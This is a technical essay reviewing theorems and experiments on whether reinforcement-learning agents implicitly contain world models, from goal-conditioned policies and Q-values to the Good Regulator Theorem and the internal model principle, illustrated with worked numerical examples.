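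In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot might choose between the door opening on each of the first three tries (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) and the door staying shut on the first try (probability 0.3). It should choose the three openings. If the run is four openings instead, it should choose the shut door, because 0.7⁴ is only 0.24. From these two choices, an observer can work out that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

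Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The observer's estimates were still fairly accurate. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100. For those with 500 steps, the errors were 0.171 and 0.156. This suggests that good average performance may be enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent needs a world model to achieve low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance.

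The agents in the experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan, while the observer saw only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent is known to have, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

Beyond depth 100, longer goals hardly reduced the error in the observer's estimates. At depth 600, the average error was still 0.031 for the agents with the most experience. Those agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and frequencies based on 100 tries are typically wrong by about that much. The observer's estimates were probably converging on the agents' own slightly mistaken models rather than the true probabilities.

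### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem doesn't cover stochastic policies or environments that the agent can't fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

A random policy might go left 80% of the time for a given k, so the observer looks for the point where the more frequent first move changes. This works only if the failure rate is below 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its first move and then rings the bell ten times always has at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate is therefore never more than 0.5, but the observer learns nothing about the door from its first moves. At k = 6, for example, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.5, and the best possible chance is 0.65.

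Cifuentes also proves that the same result holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing useful. For example, a blindfolded robot that wanders around the building at random with no deadline will eventually reach the door and ring the bell ten times, although it may not know that it has done so. Its only decision is the first move, and to make that well it must respond to k in a way that fits the door's true chance of opening.

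Cifuentes finds this result counterintuitive and explains that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the door, which the robot can't see. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, an optimal robot might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

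Cifuentes shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two sequences, such as the choice between three openings in a row and one failure. The original composite goal joins every possible sequence of open and shut with "or", which for ten tries means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)/N as the number of tries N grows, faster than the 1/√N in the original bound.

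### Checking one transition at a time

A real agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly, so a single failure rate across all goals can be uninformative. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks each transition separately, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on only one transition probability.

Each goal offers a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If a door opens with probability P = 0.7 on each try, then in ten tries it opens exactly six times with probability 0.20, seven times with probability 0.27 and eight times with probability 0.23. An optimal robot therefore chooses seven openings over either six or eight. From those two choices, an observer who doesn't know P can conclude that it is between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 to 0.73.

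For a failure rate below 0.5 on these goals, Lu and colleagues give this limit on the error:

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the three limits for P = 0.7 and 50 tries:

| Failure rate δ | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, random policies | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.469 |

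The limit of Lu and colleagues is much tighter for nearly optimal agents, but almost useless at a failure rate of 0.4. To certify a transition, the observer checks whether its true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply, so the observer must already know that probability, at least approximately, from a simulator or recorded data. The method is therefore better for auditing an agent in a known environment than for discovering how an unknown environment works.

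In one experiment, errors on certified transitions fell as the number of tries increased, while errors on uncertified ones stayed high. Another experiment used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at uncertified ones. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with an explicit model they had estimated from their experience.

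### Strictly reactive policies

The original theorem allows policies to use their history. A strictly reactive policy can't use its history, so if it is also deterministic, it always takes the same action in the same state when given the same goal. No deterministic, strictly reactive policy can meet the theorem's standard of competence.

Suppose the goal is to go left at the fork and later to go right there. A robot with memory can do this with certainty. A deterministic reactive robot always fails, because it goes the same way every time it reaches the fork. Its failure rate is 1 at a depth of only two, so the theorem places no limit on the error.

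Lu and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a different way. They prove that if a deterministic memoryless policy is not optimal, then for any limit δ below 1, its failure rate reaches or exceeds δ at some depth. Suppose a robot achieves some goal with 90% of the best possible chance. If a longer goal requires it to achieve that goal seven times, returning to the start each time, its chance falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the best possible. The shortfall is then about 52%, which exceeds a limit of δ = 0.5.

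This argument assumes that the robot acts the same way whether its goal is to do something once or seven times. A goal-conditioned policy receives a different input in each case, so it might act differently. The example of going left and then right doesn't rely on this assumption, and it applies to every deterministic reactive policy.

However, the proof of Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals, and these require hardly any memory. After the first move, the robot keeps returning to the door and ringing, so it doesn't need to count how often the door has opened. If it starts at the fork and both branches lead to the door, it can always go left there when its goal is at most k openings and always go right when its goal is more than k. A deterministic reactive policy can then do as well as any other.

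If the robot starts at the door, this no longer works. Its first move must be left or right, and a deterministic reactive robot would make the same move every time it returned, so it would never ring the bell. A little randomness solves the problem. Suppose the robot takes its preferred first action with probability 0.99 in every state, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. It usually starts correctly, and since there is no deadline, it eventually rings the bell ten times. Its chance of success is at least 99% of the best possible, and Cifuentes's argument for random policies applies to it. An observer could recover the door's chance of opening from this strictly reactive policy, although the robot would be very bad at delivering parcels on time.

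A reactive policy can therefore encode an accurate model if it responds correctly to enough different goals. But many reactive policies do not take a goal as input. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies how much such a policy reveals about its environment. An observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which deterministic reactive policy is optimal for a given reward. If there are n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

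The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. With n states and m actions, each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and learning which policy is optimal rules out the environments in every other share. If there are two actions, this gives one bit of information per state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it gives about 46 bits in total, but a full model of such an environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves most details of the environment undetermined.

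Harwood and colleagues' result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and they consider rewards more natural than the long composite goals in the original theorem. But the result requires the agent to see the full state. When an agent faces uncertainty, *What Capable Agents Must Know* shows that strong average performance can require memory that works like a belief state, so a strictly reactive policy can't perform that well in the cases this theorem covers.

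### The true probability or the robot's own

Suppose a badly trained robot faces the same door, which opens with probability 0.7, but the robot switches from right to left at k = 3. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will estimate that the door opens with probability 0.3. In fact, the robot is making a serious mistake, because at k = 3 it aims for at most three openings in ten tries, which has only about a 1% chance.

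Lu and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a policy falls short of a given standard on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment under which it would meet that standard. The false model gets at least one transition probability wrong by more than a minimum amount. From behaviour alone, an observer can't tell a competent robot at a door that opens 30% of the time from a badly trained robot at a door that opens 70% of the time.

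Richens and colleagues also consider a definition of competence that uses the agent's own model instead of the true transition probabilities. The agent's choices must have at least 1 − δ times the best chance of success *according to that model*. The rest of the proof stays the same, but the method now recovers the agent's model. For the badly trained robot, it gives 0.3 as the probability that the robot itself assigns to the door opening.

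The original definition yields a recoverable prediction about the real door, and the altered one yields an as-if belief. The altered definition assumes that the agent has a model and acts fairly consistently with it, so the result can't be evidence that the model exists. Measuring how often the door really opens can show whether the original definition applies, but not whether the altered one does.

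The blogger kosti gives a simple example of this difficulty in *Turns out general agents contain world models*. A player can bet that a ten-sided die will show 1, for a prize of $50, or that it will show any other number, for a smaller prize. A player who uses the true probability of 0.1 should switch to the second bet when its prize rises above about $5.56. If the player switches at $10 instead, the choice fits a probability of 1/6 for a 1. But kosti points out that the player may know the true probability and either be following a rule of thumb or not know how to apply that probability.

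Even so, an as-if belief found this way is harder to invent than one fitted to a single choice. Ten tries at the door give eleven values of k, from 0 to 10, and so 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns of first moves. Only 11 of these fit a robot that always picks the likelier option under one fixed probability, because such a robot can switch only once, from right to left. Eleven moves chosen by coin toss would fit some probability about once in 186 attempts. Savage's approach, by contrast, can assign beliefs even to a policy that acts purely at random. A higher failure rate would allow more patterns, so the test is strict only for an agent that closely follows its model.

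### A lookup table over goals

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Suppose a robot at the fork follows a table with eleven rows of instructions for the door. The instruction is "go right" for k from 0 to 6 and "go left" for k from 7 to 10. An observer can infer from the table that the door opens with probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, but the robot doesn't store this probability or calculate anything from it.

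The table still qualifies under the theorem's reasoning, because the proof concerns only which action the policy gives for each state and goal. The table would not need to be very large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 combinations of a state, an action and a different next state. With 50 tries there are 51 values of k, so the first moves for all these combinations would fit in 96,900 rows. The proof doesn't require the policy to handle every composite goal, which would take an impossibly large table, since Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

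Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, and that there is no model-free path to general agents. The first claim goes slightly beyond the proof, which doesn't consider where the policy came from. An engineer who knows how often the door opens could write the table by hand, in which case the engineer did the learning. The robot could also fill in the table by trying both first moves many times for each k and keeping the more successful one. It would then have learned all the information in the model without estimating the door's chance of opening. Training can therefore be model-free in the sense used here, even when the resulting policy encodes a model.

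To find out whether a robot uses a single stored probability, an engineer would have to change something inside it. Changing one row of the table affects the robot's choice for only one value of k. If another robot calculates its choices from a stored 0.7, replacing that number with 0.3 changes many of them. The robot would then switch at 3 instead of 7 in ten tries, and at 15 instead of 35 in fifty.

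In an intermediate case, a robot might follow the rule "go right if k is less than 0.7 times the number of tries". This rule contains the right number, and changing it would shift the robot's choices for any number of tries. But the rule doesn't cover the choice between three openings in a row and one failure. A robot that used the same stored 0.7 for both kinds of goal would have a stronger claim to hold a prediction about the door.

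## Do learned values contain predictions of what happens next?

Many trained agents store Q-values rather than probabilities. The robot at the fork stores 3.6 for left and 2.7 for right, but no probability that either door will open. An observer who can read the 3.6 still learns more than one who only sees the robot go left. The left parcel is worth 5 and arrives one step later, so finding the left door open is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and finding it shut is worth nothing. If the stored value is accurate, the left door opens with probability 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8. The robot's choice showed only that the left door was at least 1.2 times as likely to open as the right one.

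The observer has to know what the parcel is worth, how much the robot discounts later rewards, and that the door either opens or stays shut. Without these facts, the observer can read the 3.6 only as a forecast of reward.

### Learning to predict reward, and other things

Write V(s) for the value of a state s, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. *Q-learning* finds Q-values without a model. Each time the robot takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r and arrives in some next state s′. It then moves its stored Q(s, a) a small part of the way towards r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. With enough experience, the stored values approach numbers that satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

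Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. For going left at the fork, the equation gives 3.6, as before. The robot never estimates the left door's 0.8 chance of opening, but that probability affects the stored value because the robot finds the door open on about four trips in five.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats a value function as the exact answer to a question about how much reward will follow. A learned value is an approximate answer, and it is more accurate the closer it is to the exact one. The stored 3.6 can therefore be right or wrong about the future without referring to doors. It is right if going left brings an average discounted reward of 3.6.

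A *general value function* predicts the total of any signal the designer chooses, which need not be reward. The designer also chooses which policy the prediction is about, when to stop counting, and what to add at the end. In a game, if the signal is 1 for every move until the end, the function predicts how many more moves the game will last. At the fork, a designer could count 1 if the left door opens and 0 if it stays shut, with no discounting. The same kind of learning would then arrive at 0.8, the probability that the door opens.

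Ordinary rewards sometimes make a learned value a prediction too. If a win at chess scores 1, anything else scores 0 and there is no discounting, the Q-value of a move is the chance of winning after it. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays without search to learn estimates of this kind from an engine. Such an estimate is a prediction about the result of the game, but it doesn't specify the opponent's next move.

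Sutton and colleagues built a system of many small learners, called demons, and tested it on a wheeled robot. Each demon learns the answer to one question, such as whether the light sensor will give a high reading if the robot follows a wall as far as it can. Demons can also use each other's answers. For example, one might learn how likely the robot is to bump into something within a few seconds of moving at random, and another might use that prediction to learn whether following the wall to its end leaves the robot near an obstacle. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report that a mobile robot had already learned thousands of general value functions accurately in real time, but only about one policy at a time, and they extended the approach to many policies at once.

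The *successor representation*, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, predicts visits to states. Its entry S(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. If R(s′) is the reward in state s′, then

V(s) = sum over s′ of S(s, s′) × R(s′)

At the fork, going left leads to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 discounted visits to an open left door, and going right leads to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 discounted visits to an open right door. Multiplying these by the parcels' values of 5 and 6 gives 3.6 and 2.7 again. A robot that stores these visits separately from the rewards can change direction when a parcel loses its value, as can the robot that stores each door's chance of opening.

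The predicted visits depend on the policy as well as the environment. In a building with more turnings, they would show where the robot goes if it keeps to its old routes, which may not include the best route to a new parcel. However, an observer who knows γ can use them to recover all the transition probabilities under that policy. The matrix of predicted visits, S, is the inverse of I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and T contains those probabilities, so the observer can invert S and solve for T.

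### When learning values amounts to learning a model

In a large environment, an agent can't store a value for every state. It may instead describe each state by a few features, such as the distance to a door, and estimate the state's value as a weighted sum of them. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) compares two ways to find the weights for a fixed policy and proves that both give the same weights. The model-free way adjusts the weights until the values are as consistent with the Bellman equation as the features allow. The model-based way first fits a linear model that predicts the reward and the average next value of each feature, and then calculates the exact values in that model.

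This linear model predicts average features, not which state comes next. It can also be badly wrong when the values are exactly right. Parr and colleagues point out that this happens when an agent's only feature is the true value of the state. Suppose a robot leaves a lift, gets nothing on the way to a door, and there collects a parcel worth 1, which ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the lift is worth 0.9 and the door is worth 1. If these values are the only feature, the best-fitting linear model makes these predictions:

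| State | True reward | Predicted reward | True value of next state | Predicted value of next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Door | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |

All four predictions are wrong, but their errors cancel. Adding the predicted reward to 0.9 times the predicted next value gives 0.9 for the lift and 1 for the door, apart from rounding.

### Different dynamics, same values

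*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if both give the same results in the Bellman equation. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that a model trained to be value equivalent can ignore parts of the environment that don't matter for the task, and can outperform a conventional model of the same capacity. But value equivalence makes it harder to infer an agent's predictions from its values.

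*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with no randomness and a single goal worth 1. The value of a state is γ^d, where γ is the discount factor and d is the state's distance from the goal in steps. With γ = 0.9, every state three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If two corridors are both three steps from the goal, moving into either one has the same Q-value. The Q-value shows whether the move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not where the agent ends up.

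If no two states have the same value, a single goal is enough in an environment without randomness. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to give the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

If γ is 0.9 and a move with no immediate reward has a Q-value of 0.63, the next state must be the one worth 0.7, because 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. Adamczyk shows that, for this γ, the method is guaranteed to find the right next state even with inexact Q-values, as long as none is wrong by more than about 0.23 times the smallest gap between two states' values. In a small test with very precise values, it found the correct next state for every state and action.

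Adamczyk suggests using several value functions when states share a value. If an agent's values for one goal show that a move leads to corridor A or B, and its values for another goal show that the move leads to B or C, the move leads to B. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), in *World Value Functions*, had earlier made every state a goal and pointed out that an observer can then solve the Bellman equations for the transition probabilities. They tested this in a grid of four rooms. Some of the predicted moves were wrong because the agent's values weren't close to optimal for every state and goal, but the method worked better when they considered only nearby states.

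### Inverting the Bellman equation

Letcher and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. Suppose an agent has Q-values for several goals, and that goal g pays a reward r(s′, g) on arrival in state s′. The total worth of arriving there is

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

The observer must know the rewards and the discount factor, and can calculate V from the agent's Q-values and policy. The Q-value of an action is the average worth of the states it may lead to:

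Q(s, a, g) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g)

There is one such equation for every goal. If M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each next state, P is a column of unknown probabilities, and Q is a column of Q-values, the equations together are

MP = Q

For example, a delivery robot enters an unreliable lift that may let it out on floor 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. For the robot's first goal, arriving on these floors is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the Q-value of entering the lift is 0.7:

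0.9p₁ + 0.9p₂ + 0.5p₃ = 0.7

The probabilities add up to 1, so p₁ + p₂ = 1 − p₃. Substituting this gives 0.9 − 0.4p₃ = 0.7, so p₃ = 0.5. The first goal doesn't determine how the other 0.5 divides between floors 1 and 2, because both floors are worth the same under that goal.

For the second goal, the floors are worth 1, 0 and 0.5, and the Q-value is 0.55:

p₁ + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

This gives p₁ = 0.3, which leaves p₂ = 0.2.

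The second goal is useful because it makes floor 1 worth much more than floor 2. If the floors were worth 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 instead, the correct Q-value would be 0.506. Overestimating it by 0.002 would change the calculated p₁ from 0.3 to 0.4.

For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use *P-learning*, which reverses Q-learning by adjusting a model of the environment to fit the agent's Q-values. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities, works out how far the Q-values are from satisfying the Bellman equation under that guess, and changes the guess to reduce the mismatch. It needs no new data from the environment.

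If there are too few goals to determine the probabilities, the result depends partly on the observer's starting guess. Suppose an observer has only the first goal for the lift and uses a version of P-learning that always keeps valid probabilities. A guess of one third for each floor ends at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while a guess of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 ends at 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. In both cases the agent's values determine the 0.5 for floor 3, but the split between floors 1 and 2 depends on the guess.

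### How many goals are enough?

Letcher and colleagues prove that a unique model follows from exact Q-values under these conditions:

| Environment | Number of goals that suffices |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states, no randomness | One |
| At most N possible next states for each action, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N possible next states for each action, but the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
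| Finitely many states, any randomness | As many as there are states |
| Continuous states, no randomness | Enough to cover the whole state space, or a large finite number if rewards fall off smoothly with distance |
| Continuous states with randomness | Infinitely many, with a proof only for policies that ignore the goal |

The lift has three possible next states, so two goals were enough. The results for finitely many states hold for almost every choice of rewards. The maze was an exception because its single goal left some states tied, but adding small random amounts to the rewards would almost certainly break the ties. For continuous states with d dimensions and no randomness, as few as 2d + 1 goals can be enough, but only if the policy ignores the goal and the value function is extremely smooth.

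Q-values for one goal over different time horizons can't generally replace Q-values for more goals. Suppose an action takes a robot to one of three docks, where it stays for good and receives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 at every step. The robot receives an average of 2 per step if each dock has a probability of one third, and also if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The Q-value of the action is therefore the same in both cases, whatever the discount factor.

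A unique model may still be false. If an agent has as many goals as there are states, MP = Q has exactly one solution for almost any numbers substituted for the agent's Q-values, and that solution may not even consist of probabilities. If the Q-value for the lift robot's second goal were 0.95 instead of 0.55, p₁ would be 0.7 and p₂ would be −0.2, so no beliefs about the lift could explain its values. A method that only allows valid probabilities would still return the nearest fit, so an observer also needs to check how far the Q-values implied by that fit are from the agent's own.

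### Experiments with model-free agents

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on agents trained with a form of Q-learning. To check each extracted model, they used it to plan for goals the agent had never trained on, and compared the results with the best possible ones.

FourRooms is a grid with 68 open cells, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. The new tasks included reaching a target cell while avoiding an unsafe one. Each version of the grid had a different amount of randomness:

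| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Results on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always as intended | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | As intended half the time, and to one side or the other the rest of the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As intended, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

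The first two versions made the problem easier for the method. In the deterministic grid, Letcher and colleagues added random amounts to the rewards to prevent ties, and the method assumed that each move had only one outcome. In the windy grid, the method considered only the current cell and its four neighbours as possible next states. That left five unknown probabilities instead of 68, and the theory requires exactly four goals when there are five known possibilities. The teleporting grid had no such restriction, but 20 goals were enough, even though the theorem guarantees success only with 68. This may be because most moves in that grid have only one possible outcome.

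Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, and its state includes the angles and speeds of both. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. The learned Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This may be because the method compares the agent's values with one another, so errors that affect neighbouring states in the same way may largely cancel.

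The low error may also be partly due to the model's form, since it predicts changes from the current state and initially predicts almost no change. If the arm moves little per step, even a model that predicts no movement could have a small error. Planning is a more demanding test because it requires knowing what different actions do. Using the extracted model, Letcher and colleagues found nearly optimal policies for reaching a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint speeds. The agent had never received a reward that depended directly on joint speeds.

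They also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten runs per size. Agents that earned more reward on the training goals almost always contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The models come from the agents' Q-values, so better-trained Q-values could improve both reward and model accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better models made the agents perform better.

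In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions, and the model they extracted had an error of 0.0067. They used it to plan for three new tasks:

- reach a certain speed;
- reach the top of the hill without going too fast;
- take the shortest route to either of two positions.

Another agent was trained on four target velocities instead. The two agents' models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different goals can contain similar models. The similarity could come partly from the extraction method, which used the same kind of network and the same starting assumption for both agents.

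In all these experiments, the researchers did the planning. The agent trained on positions had no Q-values for reaching a velocity, and it didn't use the extracted model to choose its actions. The experiments show that researchers can recover accurate predictions from the agent's values, which is weaker than showing that the agent contains a forecast of the next state.

Each Q-value is an internal forecast of reward, but the lift robot has no stored probability for floor 3 that an engineer could change. To make the robot act as if p₃ were 0.3 and p₁ were 0.5, the engineer would have to raise the first Q-value from 0.7 to 0.78 and the second from 0.55 to 0.65. More goals would mean more numbers to change. A neural network might calculate all the Q-values from a shared internal prediction, but we can't tell from the Q-values alone whether it does.

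### When only the policy is available

A policy that always takes the best action shows which action has the highest Q-value, but not by how much. Suppose the robot can also take the stairs, which have a Q-value of 0.6 for its first goal. It takes the lift because the lift's Q-value is higher, at 0.7. An observer who knew the worth of each floor and the stairs, but not the Q-value of the lift, could infer only that 0.9 − 0.4p₃ is at least 0.6, so the chance of arriving on floor 3 could be anything up to 0.75. With the lift's Q-value, the observer could calculate that the chance is 0.5. In practice, the observer would usually need the agent's stored values to know even the worth of the floors and the stairs.

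An observer can learn more about an agent's Q-values if its policy is partly random. Under the common *softmax* rule, the agent chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, and the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between their Q-values. An observer who knows the constant of proportionality can calculate this difference, but not the Q-values themselves.

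Some agents never learn Q-values, so Letcher and colleagues' method doesn't cover them. *Policy-gradient* training, for example, changes the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to good results. It often uses estimates of V to judge those results, but the finished policy doesn't need them, and V alone doesn't show the value of each action. For agents without Q-values, an observer can vary the goals and infer probabilities from the choices, as Richens and colleagues do, or look for predictions in the network's internal activity.

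## Can an observer always describe a successful controller as holding beliefs?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that anything that controls a system as well as possible, without needless complexity, must be a model of that system. If so, a thermostat that works well is a model of the room it heats, however simple its wiring. This argument for hidden models is much older than those of Richens and colleagues, which requires a policy that pursues many goals, and Letcher and colleagues, which requires stored Q-values. It requires neither.

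### What Conant and Ashby proved

A *regulator* is a controller that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby describe one with three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

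H(Z) = −(sum over z of p(z) × log₂ p(z))

Suppose each day is equally likely to be frosty or mild. With the heating on, a room reaches 20 degrees on a frosty day and 25 on a mild one. With the heating off, it reaches 15 and 20. A regulator that turns the heating on only when it is frosty always produces 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is 0. If the regulator instead tosses a coin on frosty days to decide whether to turn the heating on, the room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 15 the rest, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

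The proof generalises this example. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same system state with actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore never varies the outcome for a given state. It might still pick at random between two actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the regulator takes one action for each state, so R is a function of S.

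Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They conclude that the brain must model its environment. Researchers still rely on the result. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, an advice paper for robotics students cites it as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

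The Good Regulator Theorem doesn't show that an observer can always describe a successful controller as holding beliefs. In 2016 the mathematician John Baez complained that the paper presenting the theorem never clearly states its hypotheses or its conclusion. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem treats "is a model of" as meaning only "is a function of", which is too weak. Under that definition, a regulator that copies the system's state as its output would count as a model, and so would one that always does the same thing, because a constant is also a function.

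Wentworth's other main objection is that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators with imperfect information but doesn't strengthen the definition of a model.

Low entropy can also be a poor measure of success. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C), which is a good regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard. A commenter on Harwood's post argues that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the weather that disturbs it. Harwood replies that one can divide time into steps, so that the outcome of one step influences the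 regulator's next action.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth also proves a version of the theorem in which the regulator really does have to store something like a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds and then acts. The proof needs four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- it has to keep some information from the first round until it acts;
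- it keeps as little as possible;
- the second round can set it many different tasks, so that any two different conclusions from the first round call for different actions in at least one task.

Under these conditions, what the regulator keeps must correspond exactly to the probabilities that the first round of information supports.

Suppose a robot reads a record of how often the doors opened, and later learns what the parcels are worth. One record implies that the left and right doors open with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and another implies 0.7 and 0.5. If the right parcel turns out to be worth 1.5 times the left one, the robot should go left after the first record, because 0.8 is more than 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and right after the second, because 0.7 is less. It must therefore remember something different after each record. But a record that implies 0.4 and 0.25 always calls for the same choice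 as one that implies 0.8 and 0.5, so choosing between these two doors is too narrow a set of tasks to require the robot to store both probabilities.

A reactive policy keeps nothing from one input to the next, so the result doesn't apply to it while it acts. It could apply to training, if we treat the training data as the first round and the network's weights as what it keeps. But trained networks rarely make the best possible decisions, and ordinary training doesn't force them to store as little as possible.

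### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the *internal model principle*, which dates from the 1970s. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory blog post, discusses the usual slogan, which is roughly that a controller using feedback has to contain a working model of its surroundings. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a general version of it that rests on four assumptions:

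1. The environment runs by itself, and the controller sees the full state of the thing it controls.
2. Wherever the system starts, it eventually reaches its target and stays there.
3. Once on target, the controller runs without reacting to the thing it controls.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Once a solar panel faces the sun, its controller can keep it facing the sun by turning it with clockwork. The state of the clockwork then depends only on the sun's position and changes in step with it. In this sense, the controller models the sun.

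Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify and point out that many controllers violate the third. A thermostat in a draughty room, for example, has to keep reacting to the temperature. A controller whose only state is its last reading can meet the third assumption only if that reading stops changing. Its state then stops changing too, and a model with a single state can't track anything. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle* suggested that the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but added that control theorists believe the assumptions hold for real controllers that work.

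### Interpretation maps

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask whether an observer can assign beliefs to the device's states so that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. They don't look for a copy of the environment inside the device.

The observer chooses a hidden variable and a model of how that variable changes and produces the device's inputs. An *interpretation map* assigns each state of the device a probability distribution over the hidden variable. When an input moves the device to a new state, the new state's distribution must be the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old distribution and the input, unless the old distribution ruled that input out.

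One of their examples is a machine that an observer can interpret as inferring a coin's bias from its flips. Suppose the machine counts heads and tails. An observer could interpret it as initially treating every bias as equally likely. After a single head, its probability that the next flip will be heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Another observer could interpret it as certain that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, with each equally likely at first. The same head then raises the probability from 1/2 to only 0.52. Both interpretations obey Bayes' rule at every count, so the same machine in the same state fits two different forecasts. An observer could also interpret it as certain that the coin is fair, in which case its forecast never changes.

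Baltieri and colleagues connect these maps to the internal model principle by showing that every model of the kind the principle describes also yields an interpretation map, though it uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. In these maps, the beliefs for different states never overlap, and observations don't affect them. For instance, the solar panel's clockwork moves from one "belief" about the sun to the next without observing it.

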